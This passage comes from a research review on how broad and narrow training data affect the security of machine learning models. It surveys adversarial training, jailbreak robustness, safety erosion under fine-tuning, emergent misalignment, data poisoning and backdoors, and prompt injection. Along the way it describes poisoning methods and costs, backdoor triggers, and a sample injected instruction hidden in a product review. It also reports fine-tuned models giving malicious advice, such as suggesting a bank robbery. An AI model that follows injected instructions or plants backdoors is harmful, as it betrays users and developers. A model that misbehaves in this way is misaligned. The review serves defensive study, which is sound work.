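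These percentages count every wrong answer on an attacked image, including those the detector would have got wrong without the attack. Such errors were more common on the new videos, where the original detectors had an AUC of 0.798, compared with 0.954 on the familiar ones. They can't explain why adversarial training made the results worse, because the training slightly improved the AUC on new videos.

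The researchers also left out each attack in turn, training on the other two and testing on the missing one. This is closer to a developer's real position, since developers can't train on attacks that nobody has invented yet. Comparing the results with those for training on single attacks shows whether adding the second attack helped. These figures are for familiar videos and the same architecture.

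| Attack missing from training | No adversarial training | Better of the two single-attack results | Training on both other attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FPBA | 85.8 | 29.5 | 35.7 |
| FGSM | 71.7 | 31.1 | 29.7 |
| PGD | 99.6 | 50.6 | 29.7 |

Training on two attacks protected the detectors much better against PGD than training on one. The number of attacks made almost no difference against FGSM, and training on two protected less well against FPBA than training on PGD alone. Serrano and colleagues concluded that diverse attacks improve resistance to unseen ones, but only the PGD result supports this clearly. On new videos, detectors trained on two attacks were more vulnerable to the third than detectors with no adversarial training. For example, training on the other two attacks raised errors under FPBA from 45.5 to 64.1 percent when the architecture was the same.

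All these attacks were designed against the original detectors, not the retrained ones. An attacker who could study a retrained detector would probably do better, so even the 1.1 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of security.

Training against a broader range of attacks can also involve conflicting aims. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) noted in *Generalist++* that training against attacks with an ℓ∞ limit typically weakens a network against attacks with an ℓ2 limit. Their method trains separate copies of a network, one for ordinary images and one for each type of limit. During training, it averages the copies' parameters into a single network and periodically returns the average to each copy. They reported that this reduced the conflict, so combining narrowly trained copies may be a useful way to build a broadly robust network.

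### Results by kind of breadth

| Study | Kind of breadth | Controls | Result | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gowal and colleagues | Input | Number of generated images, architecture and attack fixed; realism and mixture varied | Robust accuracy rose from 55.4% to 60.7% as coverage increased | Breadth helps the defender |
| Sun and colleagues, data size | None; dataset size only | Architecture and attacks fixed for each collection | Robustness fell, then rose | Not a test of breadth |
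| Zhang and colleagues | Input, measured as distance from training data | Network fixed and attacker's limit slightly reduced in the contrast test; no broader training | A grey background raised attack success from 9.7% to 82.5% | Gaps help the attacker |
| Schumann and colleagues | Input, mixed with dataset size | Architecture and altered inputs fixed; attacks designed for rounD models | Three of four predictors had smaller errors under attack after training only on Argoverse 2 | Breadth may help the defender |
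| Mao and colleagues | Task: more tasks | Number of tasks varied on two data sets | More tasks gave more robustness, even on single tasks | Breadth helps the defender |
| *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* | Task: more classes | Total examples fixed in one series; same attack; only the final layer differed | Robustness fell | Breadth helps the attacker |
| Sun and colleagues, classes | Task: more classes | Attacks fixed; examples increased with classes | Robustness fell | Breadth helps the attacker |
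| *Measuring Dataset Granularity* | Task: closer classes | Attack steps fixed; data sets differed | Accuracy under attack fell | Close classes help the attacker |
| *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* | Task: finer labels | Same data distribution; adversarial training throughout | Robustness fell | Breadth helps the attacker |
| *Feature Averaging* | Task: finer labels | Same image collections and attack | Robust accuracy rose | Breadth helps the defender |
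| *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* | Several at once, in CLIP | Attack fixed; no narrow model for comparison | Accuracy on general objects fell from 83.7% to 4.0% under attack | Unclear |
| Serrano and colleagues | Attacks used in training | Architectures, attack limit and share of adversarial examples fixed | Errors under attack fell sharply on familiar videos and rose on new ones | Depends on the videos |

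## Language models with broad abilities and narrower safety training

A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a huge and varied collection. The developer then trains it on far fewer examples to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Premise 2 takes a different form for these models because pretraining covers far more languages, formats and subjects than safety training does, so a model may have abilities in areas where it has no safeguards. Wei and colleagues called this mismatched generalisation in *Jailbroken* (2023). *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds that safety training tends to overfit to the patterns in its limited data.

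A hypothetical model can answer questions in 50 languages on 40 subjects, which makes 2,000 combinations. Its safety training has examples in 5 languages on 20 subjects, or 100 combinations. If the safeguards work only for those combinations, the other 1,900 are unprotected. If they carry over to every language but not to new subjects, 1,000 are unprotected. If they carry over to all languages and subjects, none are. Pretraining on another 50 languages would add 2,000 unprotected combinations in the first case, 1,000 in the second and none in the third.

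Broad pretraining makes a language model vulnerable to attack only where its safety training does not generalise as widely as its abilities do. A developer could fix this by removing abilities or extending the safeguards.

### Broader safety training

Adversarial training for language models usually starts from a fixed list of harmful requests and searches for the worst small alteration of each. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argued in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that this can fail because the search misses the worst alteration or because the list leaves out whole kinds of request. They thought earlier work had concentrated on the search and neglected the list.

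Their method, distributional adversarial training, tries to correct both:

1. Take 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark, each with a response that a safe model should not give.
2. Use a second language model, which has learned prompts and responses jointly, to write 1,000 varied prompts that might naturally lead to each response.
3. Test these prompts on the model that needs protection, and keep the 16 for each behaviour that most reliably produce harmful answers. This gives 1,600 training prompts.
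4. For each prompt, find a change to the model's internal representation of the words that makes the harmful response more likely.
5. Train the model to refuse despite that change, with a penalty for drifting from its original answers to ordinary requests.

Hu and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the generated prompts can mislead the developer. Let R be the model's average worst-case loss on real harmful prompts, and R′ the same average on generated ones. If no loss is larger than M in size, then

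|R − R′| ≤ 2Mε

Here ε is the total variation distance between the distributions of generated and real prompts for a given response, averaged over harmful responses. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of prompts. If M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 0.2. The developer can't measure ε directly, because nobody knows the real distribution of harmful prompts. Keeping only 16 prompts in 1,000 also changes the distribution, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the data the researchers used.

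The researchers tested the method on Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using 100 harmful behaviours from a different benchmark and five attacks. The table gives the percentage of behaviours for which an attack succeeded. One attack uses natural-sounding prompts from the same kind of generator as the training data, and another uses less natural alterations. The last column gives the percentage of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answered.

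| Training | Natural prompts | Unnatural alterations | Any of the five attacks | Harmless requests answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversarial training | 98 | 99 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Worst-case changes to a fixed list | 88 | 0 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Varied prompts without worst-case changes | 23 | 88 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Both | 32 | 0 | 36 | 46.4 |

Training with varied prompts and training with worst-case changes each protected the model against a different attack, and neither was enough alone. Combining them made the model refuse many more harmless requests than the original model did, but no more than worst-case training on the fixed list did.

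#### Variety and relevance

The team then checked whether the additional prompts helped only because there were more of them. They trained one model on the 16 prompts per behaviour that were most likely to produce the harmful response, and another on the 16 that were least likely. When both models answered harmless requests at the same rate, the first resisted the natural-prompt attack 78 percent of the time and the second 39 percent. Training on a single high-likelihood prompt per behaviour gave 46 percent, which was still higher than training on the 16 least likely prompts.

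Variety also helped, provided that the prompts were relevant. As the number of high-likelihood prompts per behaviour rose from 1 to 16, the attack's success rate fell from 54 to 22 percent. The number of examples rose with their variety, so this result doesn't separate their effects. But the 16 low-likelihood prompts performed poorly, which suggests that the number of examples is not the main cause.

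The 22 percent is better than the 32 percent in the main results for the same attack. Some of the difference may arise because the models in the experiment on variety answered fewer harmless requests, only about 40 percent compared with 46.4 percent in the main results. The attack also resembles the training data, much as CLIP's training images resembled some of its test images, so natural prompts from a different source would be a harder test.

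These results count against the simple form of premise 2. The fully trained version of Llama3-8B had abilities about as broad as the original's, scoring 63.9 percent on a wide-ranging test of knowledge, compared with 63.8 percent. Yet the share of behaviours that at least one attack could produce fell from 100 to 36 percent. All the versions had the same broad pretraining, so its breadth can't explain the fall. The breadth and relevance of the safety data can explain it.

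### Larger models

If larger models generalise better from the existing safety data, developers may not need to extend it. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* on two families of models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. They fine-tuned most of the models to classify text, for example as spam or not spam, and then measured how often an attack made a model misclassify a text it had classified correctly.

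Among models without safety training, larger ones were harder to attack on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model, with 7.6 million parameters, and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest, with about 12 billion. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task comparing word lengths, size made no apparent difference.

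Size helped more when combined with adversarial training. On several tasks, five rounds of this training, with 1,000 examples each, reduced the attack's success rate from over 90 percent to under 20 percent. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach a given level of robustness. They were also more robust to a slightly modified attack. No model of any size reliably resisted an attack that differed more from the ones in training.

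Howe and colleagues found that when a defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep the same success rate with less than double the computation. This was true for every size of model, but the attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. The researchers thought that defenders might eventually overtake attackers if the trend continued, but this is a long extrapolation because the largest models in the study are small by 2026 standards.

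The experiment also provides little evidence about breadth. The Pythia models all learned from the same collection of about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so they differ in capacity but not in pretraining data. Qwen2.5 learned from 18 trillion tokens, 60 times as many, but it differs from Pythia in other ways too. Robustness varied less with size in the Qwen2.5 family, and Howe and colleagues suspected that its large pretraining set was part of the reason.

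More recent results are consistent with this but can't settle it. In the 2026 experiments by Hu and colleagues, at least one attack worked for every behaviour on both the original Llama3-8B and the original Qwen2.5-14B. After distributional adversarial training, at least one attack worked for 36 percent of behaviours on Llama and 18 percent on the larger Qwen. But the two models come from different developers and learned from different data, so size may not explain the difference.

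### Narrow fine-tuning and the loss of safeguards

Specialising a model through fine-tuning may not remove the mismatch between its abilities and its safety training. For example, if a driving school fine-tunes a general language model to answer learners' questions about road signs, the fine-tuning can weaken the model's safeguards while leaving in place most of the abilities that the school doesn't need. Building a task-specific model or filtering the pretraining data might keep those abilities out.

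Qi and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the developer has no bad intentions and uses common, harmless data, though the damage was smaller than with harmful data. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), Hsiung, Pang and colleagues investigated whether the damage depends on how closely the new task resembles the original safety data.

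The researchers started with two Llama-2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, that had no safety training. They trained both to follow instructions and gave them safety examples from a collection of 7,774. For each later task, they compared three sets of safety examples: the 5,000 most similar to the task, the 5,000 least similar, and 5,000 chosen at random. They measured similarity by the angle between the examples' representations inside a model.

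The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests, before and after fine-tuning on two harmless tasks. Alpaca contains 52,000 general instructions, and SAMSum contains 16,000 chat conversations with summaries. For the most and least similar sets, the "before" figures are averages over four tasks.

| Safety examples | 7B, before | 7B, after Alpaca | 7B, after SAMSum | 13B, before | 13B, after Alpaca | 13B, after SAMSum |
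| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0 | 44.7 | 39.0 | 16.7 | 52.8 | 80.3 |
| 5,000 at random | 6.7 | 41.3 | 36.7 | 11.3 | 53.3 | 76.3 |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7 | 39.7 | 35.7 | 10.3 | 48.7 | 70.0 |
| All 7,774 | 3.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 | 9.0 | 38.0 | 53.3 |

Learning to summarise chats raised the smaller model's share of unsafe answers from 3.3 to 29.7 percent, even with all the safety data. The larger model's share rose from 9.0 to 53.3 percent, so greater size did not preserve the safeguards.

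Safeguards generally lasted better when the safety examples were unlike the new task. Hsiung and colleagues argue that this happens because safeguards built on a narrow range of examples collapse when fine-tuning covers the same range. The largest gap on the harmless tasks was 10.33 percentage points, but part of the gap in the 13B model existed before fine-tuning. The pattern also had exceptions. When the researchers fine-tuned the 7B model on 100 openly harmful examples, the version with the least similar 5,000 safety examples gave unsafe answers slightly more often (69.7 percent) than the version with the most similar (67.0 percent).

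On both harmless tasks, using all the safety data worked better than any selection from it. The full collection includes the similar examples, so they aren't necessarily harmful. They may just be less useful than the examples they replace in a selection. A company that fine-tunes models for many customers can't choose safety data that differs from every customer's task, which is another reason to prefer a large and varied collection.

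This need not conflict with Hu and colleagues' finding that relevant safety data works best, because they chose prompts for their relevance to harmful behaviour, whereas Hsiung and colleagues measured similarity to the later task. The driving school would want safety examples that resemble real harmful requests, but would not want all of them to look like questions about road signs.

The narrowness of the fine-tuning data may matter too. Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama model on 100 harmless examples that all had the same format. This damaged the model's safety more than fine-tuning on 100 examples from the same data set that other researchers' method had selected because they resembled harmful data. The comparison doesn't include 100 harmless examples in varied formats, so it can't show how much of the damage came from the shared format.

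Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data restored much of the lost safety. After the 7B model with the full safety collection learned to summarise chats, 29.7 percent of its answers were unsafe without these examples, compared with 2.7 percent when they made up 3 percent of the data. The improvement was smaller after fine-tuning on Alpaca, from 32.3 to 21.7 percent.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

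Narrow fine-tuning can also teach a model to misbehave in areas that the new data never mentions, which is known as emergent misalignment. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), Betley and colleagues discovered this by fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

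Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with code and with eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each of the eight, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any subject led to broad misbehaviour, while training on correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

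Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues found the same effect in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025). They fine-tuned the model on four narrow data sets, each with a correct and a harmful version, and then asked it general questions. Before fine-tuning, 0.08 percent of its answers were misaligned. The table gives the percentage after fine-tuning, including when the researchers added 5 percent ordinary instructions to the harmful data.

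| Subject of fine-tuning | Correct answers | Harmful answers | Harmful, plus random instructions | Harmful, plus selected instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 1.34 | 4.01 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Law | 0.33 | 25.29 | 2.33 | 0.79 |
| Medicine | 0.00 | 19.75 | 4.42 | 1.48 |
| Security | 0.12 | 26.25 | 1.38 | 1.26 |

The correct and harmful versions of each data set were equally narrow, so narrowness alone can't explain the misbehaviour. The driving school's 6,000 answers about road signs would be much more worrying if they were wrong than if they were correct but specialised. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

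When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training examples, mild misbehaviour appeared once 25 percent of the health advice or 75 percent of the code was bad. But their artificial data may exaggerate the danger from honest mistakes. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on people's real errors, the model became misaligned only if its answers had also become somewhat incoherent.

#### Restoring some breadth

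To choose the instructions in the last column, Kaczér and colleagues gave each candidate a score:

s = (L_mis − L_al) / (L_al + c)

L_al measures how unlikely the answer is under the original, aligned model, and L_mis is the average of the same measure for several deliberately misaligned models. The small constant c prevents very low values of L_al from producing extreme scores. Ignoring c, an answer with L_al = 1 and L_mis = 1.5 scores 0.5, while one with equal values of L_al and L_mis scores 0. High-scoring examples are the most useful because a model that drifts towards misalignment will do badly on them.

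The researchers also removed refusals, which tended to make the model incoherent. The selected instructions reduced misaligned answers by an average of 94.3 percent across the four subjects. To imitate a company that has never seen its customer's data, the researchers used misaligned models trained on the other subjects, so the method doesn't require advance knowledge of the bad data.

The selected instructions stopped the misbehaviour from spreading to other subjects but did not correct it in the subject where it began. After training on insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to 51.6 percent of programming requests without the added instructions and 52.8 percent with them. The driving school's chatbot might therefore be polite and harmless on every subject except road signs, where it would give dangerous advice.

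Another defence penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. This also reduced the spread, but it could prevent the model from learning its new task. Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task in which the usual symbols had different meanings. On one version, the model reached 30 percent accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning, 36 percent with the selected instructions added, and 0 percent with the penalty.

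Other experiments support adding general data to the training mixture. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports six attempts to produce emergent misalignment in two models, using three sets of bad advice. Only one attempt produced significant misalignment, in 18 percent of answers, and the paper attributes the low rates to the chat data in the training mixture. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares mixtures in which general instructions make up as much as a third of the data. It reports better results from adding examples it calls self-reports, so general instructions may not be the best choice.

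#### Why the misbehaviour spreads

Forgetting safety training can't fully explain why fine-tuned models misbehave. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it misbehaved about as much as the safety-trained version. When they used reinforcement learning to reward a different model for bad answers, the version without safety training became more misaligned than the safety-trained one. Safety training may therefore give some protection against misalignment from reinforcement learning.

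Wang and colleagues proposed instead that the model learns various characters during pretraining, some of them unpleasant, and that training on bad advice strengthens the unpleasant ones. A model that adopts such a character gives the expected bad advice about cars, but also shows the character's other habits.

They tested this with a sparse autoencoder that separated GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They picked 1,000 features whose activity had increased after training on bad data, then strengthened each one in the original model. Ten had especially strong effects. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better, so the feature was a cause of the misbehaviour.

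In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public parameters. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

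If this explanation is right, a model learns many characters in broad pretraining, and narrow fine-tuning selects one. Testing the role of pretraining directly would mean pretraining similar models with and without text containing such characters, which is very expensive at full scale. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) instead uses a small artificial world with 96 combinations of subject and task, each with a normal and a misaligned version. Models were pretrained on different shares of misaligned examples, then trained to misbehave on just one combination. For tasks that were harder to learn, whether the misbehaviour spread to other combinations seemed to depend on whether the pretraining data had included misaligned examples.

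The original model also seems to influence which questions lead to misbehaviour after fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misbehaviour varied across questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

None of this explains why training would tend to produce a general change of character rather than a fault confined to one subject. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues argue that general misalignment is easier to learn because it requires a smaller change to the model's parameters and is more stable.

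The broad misalignment that a model learns from narrow training may be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had been trained to write insecure code and gave it 35 more training steps, each on four correct examples. The share of misaligned answers to general questions fell to 0.1 percent after retraining on secure code and to 0.5 percent after retraining on correct health advice. But even after longer retraining, the model retrained on health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. A developer who tests a repaired model only on general questions could miss faults that remain in the task it was first trained on.

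## Poisoned examples in broad and open data collections

The researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code chose the bad examples themselves. An outsider who wants to poison a model first has to get examples into its training data, and how easily he can do so depends partly on how wide a range of sources the data comes from. He can plant examples on a public website, but not among photographs that a company's own cars take at night or in snow.

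If each source independently has a 1 percent chance of containing planted examples, a collection drawn from 50 sources has a 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent, chance of containing some. The risk also depends on how open the sources are, so data from fifty company garages may be safer than data from one public website.

Input breadth has an indirect effect, because varied data makes planted examples harder to find. Suppose that 250 of 50,000 photographs are planted, and that a filter flags every photograph that looks unusual. If the others are all daytime pictures from the same cars, perhaps 50 genuine ones look unusual too, so 83 percent of the flagged photographs are planted. If they come from many countries and seasons, 5,000 genuine ones might look unusual, and fewer than 5 percent of the flagged photographs are planted. The developer then has to inspect 5,250 photographs or discard them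 all, including the rare conditions he wanted. (These figures are invented.)

### Poisoning web-scale collections

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two weaknesses that could let an outsider get examples into large public datasets. Many datasets contain web addresses and captions but not the images themselves, so an image can change after the maintainers record its address and before a developer downloads it. Other datasets use periodic snapshots of websites that anyone can edit, and a snapshot may preserve a malicious edit that moderators soon remove from the live site.

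The team estimated that an attacker with 60 dollars could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images. They trained a CLIP model on a private copy in which they had altered 1,000 images, 0.00025 percent of the total. The attack changed the model's classification of a chosen image 60 percent of the time.

Carlini and colleagues did not tamper with any public dataset, and they found no evidence that anyone else had used the first weakness in the two datasets they checked. But people are now trying to poison web data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) identifies 151 data-poisoning actions in online discussions. Participants disagree about whether the output of poisoning tools gets past the filters developers apply to training data. In 11 threads they claim that it does, and in 16 they expect the filters to remove it.

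Broadening the training data can also bring in less secure sources. The 2023 study estimated that an attacker could poison up to 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia articles in a snapshot, although editing limits and bans would probably keep the real figure lower. Of 35 Wikipedias in other languages, 22 were more vulnerable than the English one.

Maintainers can protect a list of web addresses by publishing a digital fingerprint of each image, so that developers can discard any image that has changed. The maintainers of six of the datasets adopted this defence, but it also discards many harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress pictures. When the team checked 3.3 million images it had first downloaded in 2018, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. A fingerprint also offers no protection if the image was already poisoned when the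 maintainers collected it.

#### Comment sections

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in the comments on web pages would reach a language model's training data. They simulated the comments instead of posting them:

1. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of a sample of 181,857 pages.
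2. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments.
3. The filters then accepted 5.5 percent of the pages that contained them.

Multiplying these gives about 0.13 percent of all pages. The estimate may be too high because it treats every comment section as open to the attacker.

The filters removed most of the planted text, but apparently not because they recognised it. They accepted 7.2 percent of pages with ordinary comments, which was not significantly different from the rate for pages with planted text. Text planted in online advertisements did not reach the training data because the extraction software missed it. A developer therefore needs to know what the software collects from a source, as well as who can write there.

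### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to attack language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents intended to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The attack did not succeed with 100. Earlier research had instead assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would mean that larger collections require more poisoned documents and that the largest models are the hardest to attack.

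The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The smallest model normally trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion, which gives these shares:

- 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035 percent
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016 percent

The number of documents the attacker needs stays near 250, so every doubling of the collection halves the share he needs. If he needed 0.0035 percent in both cases, he would have to plant about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model. Using many sources may give less protection than it appears to, because a source that supplies a fiftieth of a large collection can easily contain a few hundred documents.

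The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

The study varied the amount of data but not the number or openness of its sources, so it did not test the effect of using a broader range of sources. The researchers also put the documents directly into the training data, bypassing the collection and filtering that would stop many attempts by outsiders. The largest models were small by 2026 standards, and the planted behaviours were simple. More complicated behaviours might require more examples.

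Souly and colleagues also did not establish whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later reported, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, that a harmful behaviour planted in pretraining survived clean later training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and that the attack worked better on larger models. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another and found the opposite trend. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 percent. The results may differ because the two studies planted different kinds of behaviour.

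None of these studies compared models trained on many open sources with similar models trained on a few closed ones, so they do not test premise 2 directly.

### Rare examples and planted examples

A model trained on a broad collection may still do badly in conditions that few of the examples cover. Group robustness means performing well on every group of inputs, and researchers measure it by worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on its worst group. Developers who have labelled the groups can repeat the rare examples during training. Those without group labels have to guess which examples are rare, usually by looking for ones that are hard for the model to learn. But poisoned examples can also be hard to learn, because their labels contradict the rest of the data.

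In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a training set contains both a rare group and poisoned examples. They used the 162,770 training photographs of faces in CelebA, which a model had to sort into "blond" and "not blond". Only 0.9 percent of the photographs showed blond men. The researchers planted wrongly labelled images with a visible trigger, which made up 1 percent of the training set. They trained a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, with a method called Just Train Twice. This method trains one model, finds the training examples that it gets wrong, repeats them 50 times, and trains a second model on the result.

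The first model misclassified 96.7 percent of the blond men, 99.9 percent of the planted images and 9.8 percent of the other photographs. On these figures, repeating the misclassified images raised the planted images' share of the training data from 1 percent to roughly 7 or 8 percent. The trigger then fooled the second model on 97.7 percent of the test images that the model otherwise classified correctly. When the researchers left the planted images in the training set but prevented the method from repeating them, the trigger worked only 0.3 percent of the time. Worst-group accuracy was about 79 percent in both cases, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the attack.

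This was the most extreme result. On Waterbirds, a much smaller set of bird photographs, repeating the planted images raised the success rate of the same kind of attack from 0.5 to 20.4 percent.

A developer deciding whether to use Just Train Twice would want to compare it with ordinary training. The researchers made this comparison on CelebA with a different attack, which is meant to reduce accuracy on one group. They measured the attack's success as the proportion of that group's accuracy that the model loses.

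| Planted share of the data | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, Just Train Twice | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, Just Train Twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 43.3% | 82.2% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 14.1% | 45.0% | 77.9% |
| 2% | 0.3% | 46.8% | 45.6% | 48.2% |

The method nearly doubled worst-group accuracy and helped the attacker very little when 0.1 percent of the examples were poisoned. When 2 percent were poisoned, it brought almost no benefit and helped the attacker a great deal. Whether to use the method therefore depends on how much poisoned data is likely to get into the collection.

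#### Why difficulty does not separate them

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, planted examples look harder than any genuine group. The proof covers a two-class task in which the attacker mislabels genuine images.

1. Suppose that on the group it knows best, the first model gives the correct label an average probability of 0.95.
2. If the attacker mislabels images from this group, the model gives their new labels an average probability of 1 − 0.95 = 0.05.
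3. A genuine group could look as hard only if the model gave its wrong label an average probability of at least 0.95. The proof assumes that this does not happen, since planted examples are few.

A method that repeats the hardest examples will therefore tend to repeat the planted ones. The theorem extends the result from averages to individual images only if the probabilities vary little within each group. If a rare group averages 0.45 and the planted images average 0.05, the theorem guarantees that a planted image looks harder than a rare one over 90 percent of the time only if the standard deviation is at most about 0.046. Real photographs may well vary more than that, so the experiments are better evidence of the problem than the theorem is.

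#### Filters that remove rare examples

Filters meant to remove poisoned examples can also remove rare legitimate ones. One such filter, EPIc, removes examples whose effect on training differs from that of the others. On a random tenth of CelebA, it held the trigger's success rate to 0.1 percent, but worst-group accuracy was only 40.5 percent. When the researchers stopped it from removing rare examples, worst-group accuracy rose to 54.8 percent. Overall accuracy was about 94 percent either way. On the full dataset, however, the filter lowered worst-group accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points, less than the variation between runs.

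The researchers then tried to combine the two methods on Waterbirds, using EPIc to decide which examples Just Train Twice should not repeat. Reducing the attack's success rate below 1 percent lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points. A perfect filter would have achieved the same security with worst-group accuracy above 80 percent. The two goals are therefore compatible in principle, but they conflict here because both methods rely on similar signs that an example is difficult.

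The researchers suggested comparing new data with a small reference set that is free of poisoned examples and balanced across groups, though they warned that such a set might be hard to collect. If the developer of the British recogniser records where each photograph came from, he can take the simpler step of repeating only the company's own photographs of rare conditions, so that outsiders gain nothing from the repetition.

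### Data from a single supplier

If a narrow dataset comes from a single supplier, the public cannot tamper with it, but the developer has to trust that supplier. The NCSC points out that whoever creates, processes or labels the data directly influences the model's behaviour. It recommends vetting labellers according to the harm that mislabelling could cause. Where that is not feasible, it suggests splitting the dataset so that no labeller has access to all of it.

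Using one supplier may lower the chance that any source is compromised, but a compromised sole supplier can alter all the data, including the photographs the developer uses for testing. A developer with two independent suppliers can have both photograph some of the same signs and look for labels that disagree. This would catch crude mislabelling, but not a trigger that appears in only one supplier's photographs.

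Data from a single supplier may still come from several sources. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that vendors often have to obtain components, including training data, from elsewhere. If the recogniser's supplier fills gaps with photographs from public websites, the developer is exposed to the risks of open data without knowing it.

### Trusted, limited and synthetic data

NCSC treats untrusted data as a last resort, partly because methods for finding poisoned examples have been tested mainly in academic settings. NCSC's alternatives to untrusted data differ in who could tamper with the data and how well they cover rare conditions.

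| Data | Who could plant examples | Coverage of rare conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted photographs | Suppliers, labellers and other insiders | Good if the developer can afford to collect them |
| A limited set, stretched by altering existing photographs | The same people | Only variations on what the set already contains |
| Images from a generator trained on that set | The same people, and anyone who tampers with the generator | The generator may reproduce or amplify imbalances in the set |
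| Images from a game engine | Whoever supplies or modifies the engine | The developer can create conditions on demand, but they may have artificial features |
| Untrusted photographs | Anyone who can contribute to the source | Potentially the widest, though filters may remove rare examples |

Synthetic data can therefore replace some outside data, but a model trained on it needs testing on real photographs. The developer of the British recogniser could create snowy roads in a game engine, then test the model on a few hundred of the company's own photographs of real snow to check that it had not just learned what the engine's snow looks like.

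## Broad training with a restricted scope of use

A developer can train a model on broad data and then limit what the finished system accepts or does. Premise 3 fails if these limits remove the added risk of broad training and keep its benefit.

### Fine-tuning for a single task

Many applications send a language model a fixed instruction with text from outsiders. For example, a shop might ask a model to summarise its customers' reviews. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in that text, such as "call this product terrible" in a review, and the model follows it. General models are vulnerable because developers train them to follow instructions, and they receive the shop's instruction and the reviews as one piece of text.

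Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023), in *Jatmo*, proposed using a model that has never learned to follow instructions:

1. Collect a few hundred inputs for the task, such as sets of reviews.
2. Have a general model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, perform the task on them. This is safe because no attacker has touched these inputs.
3. Take a base model, which has had pretraining but no training in following instructions, and fine-tune it to produce the same outputs from the inputs alone.

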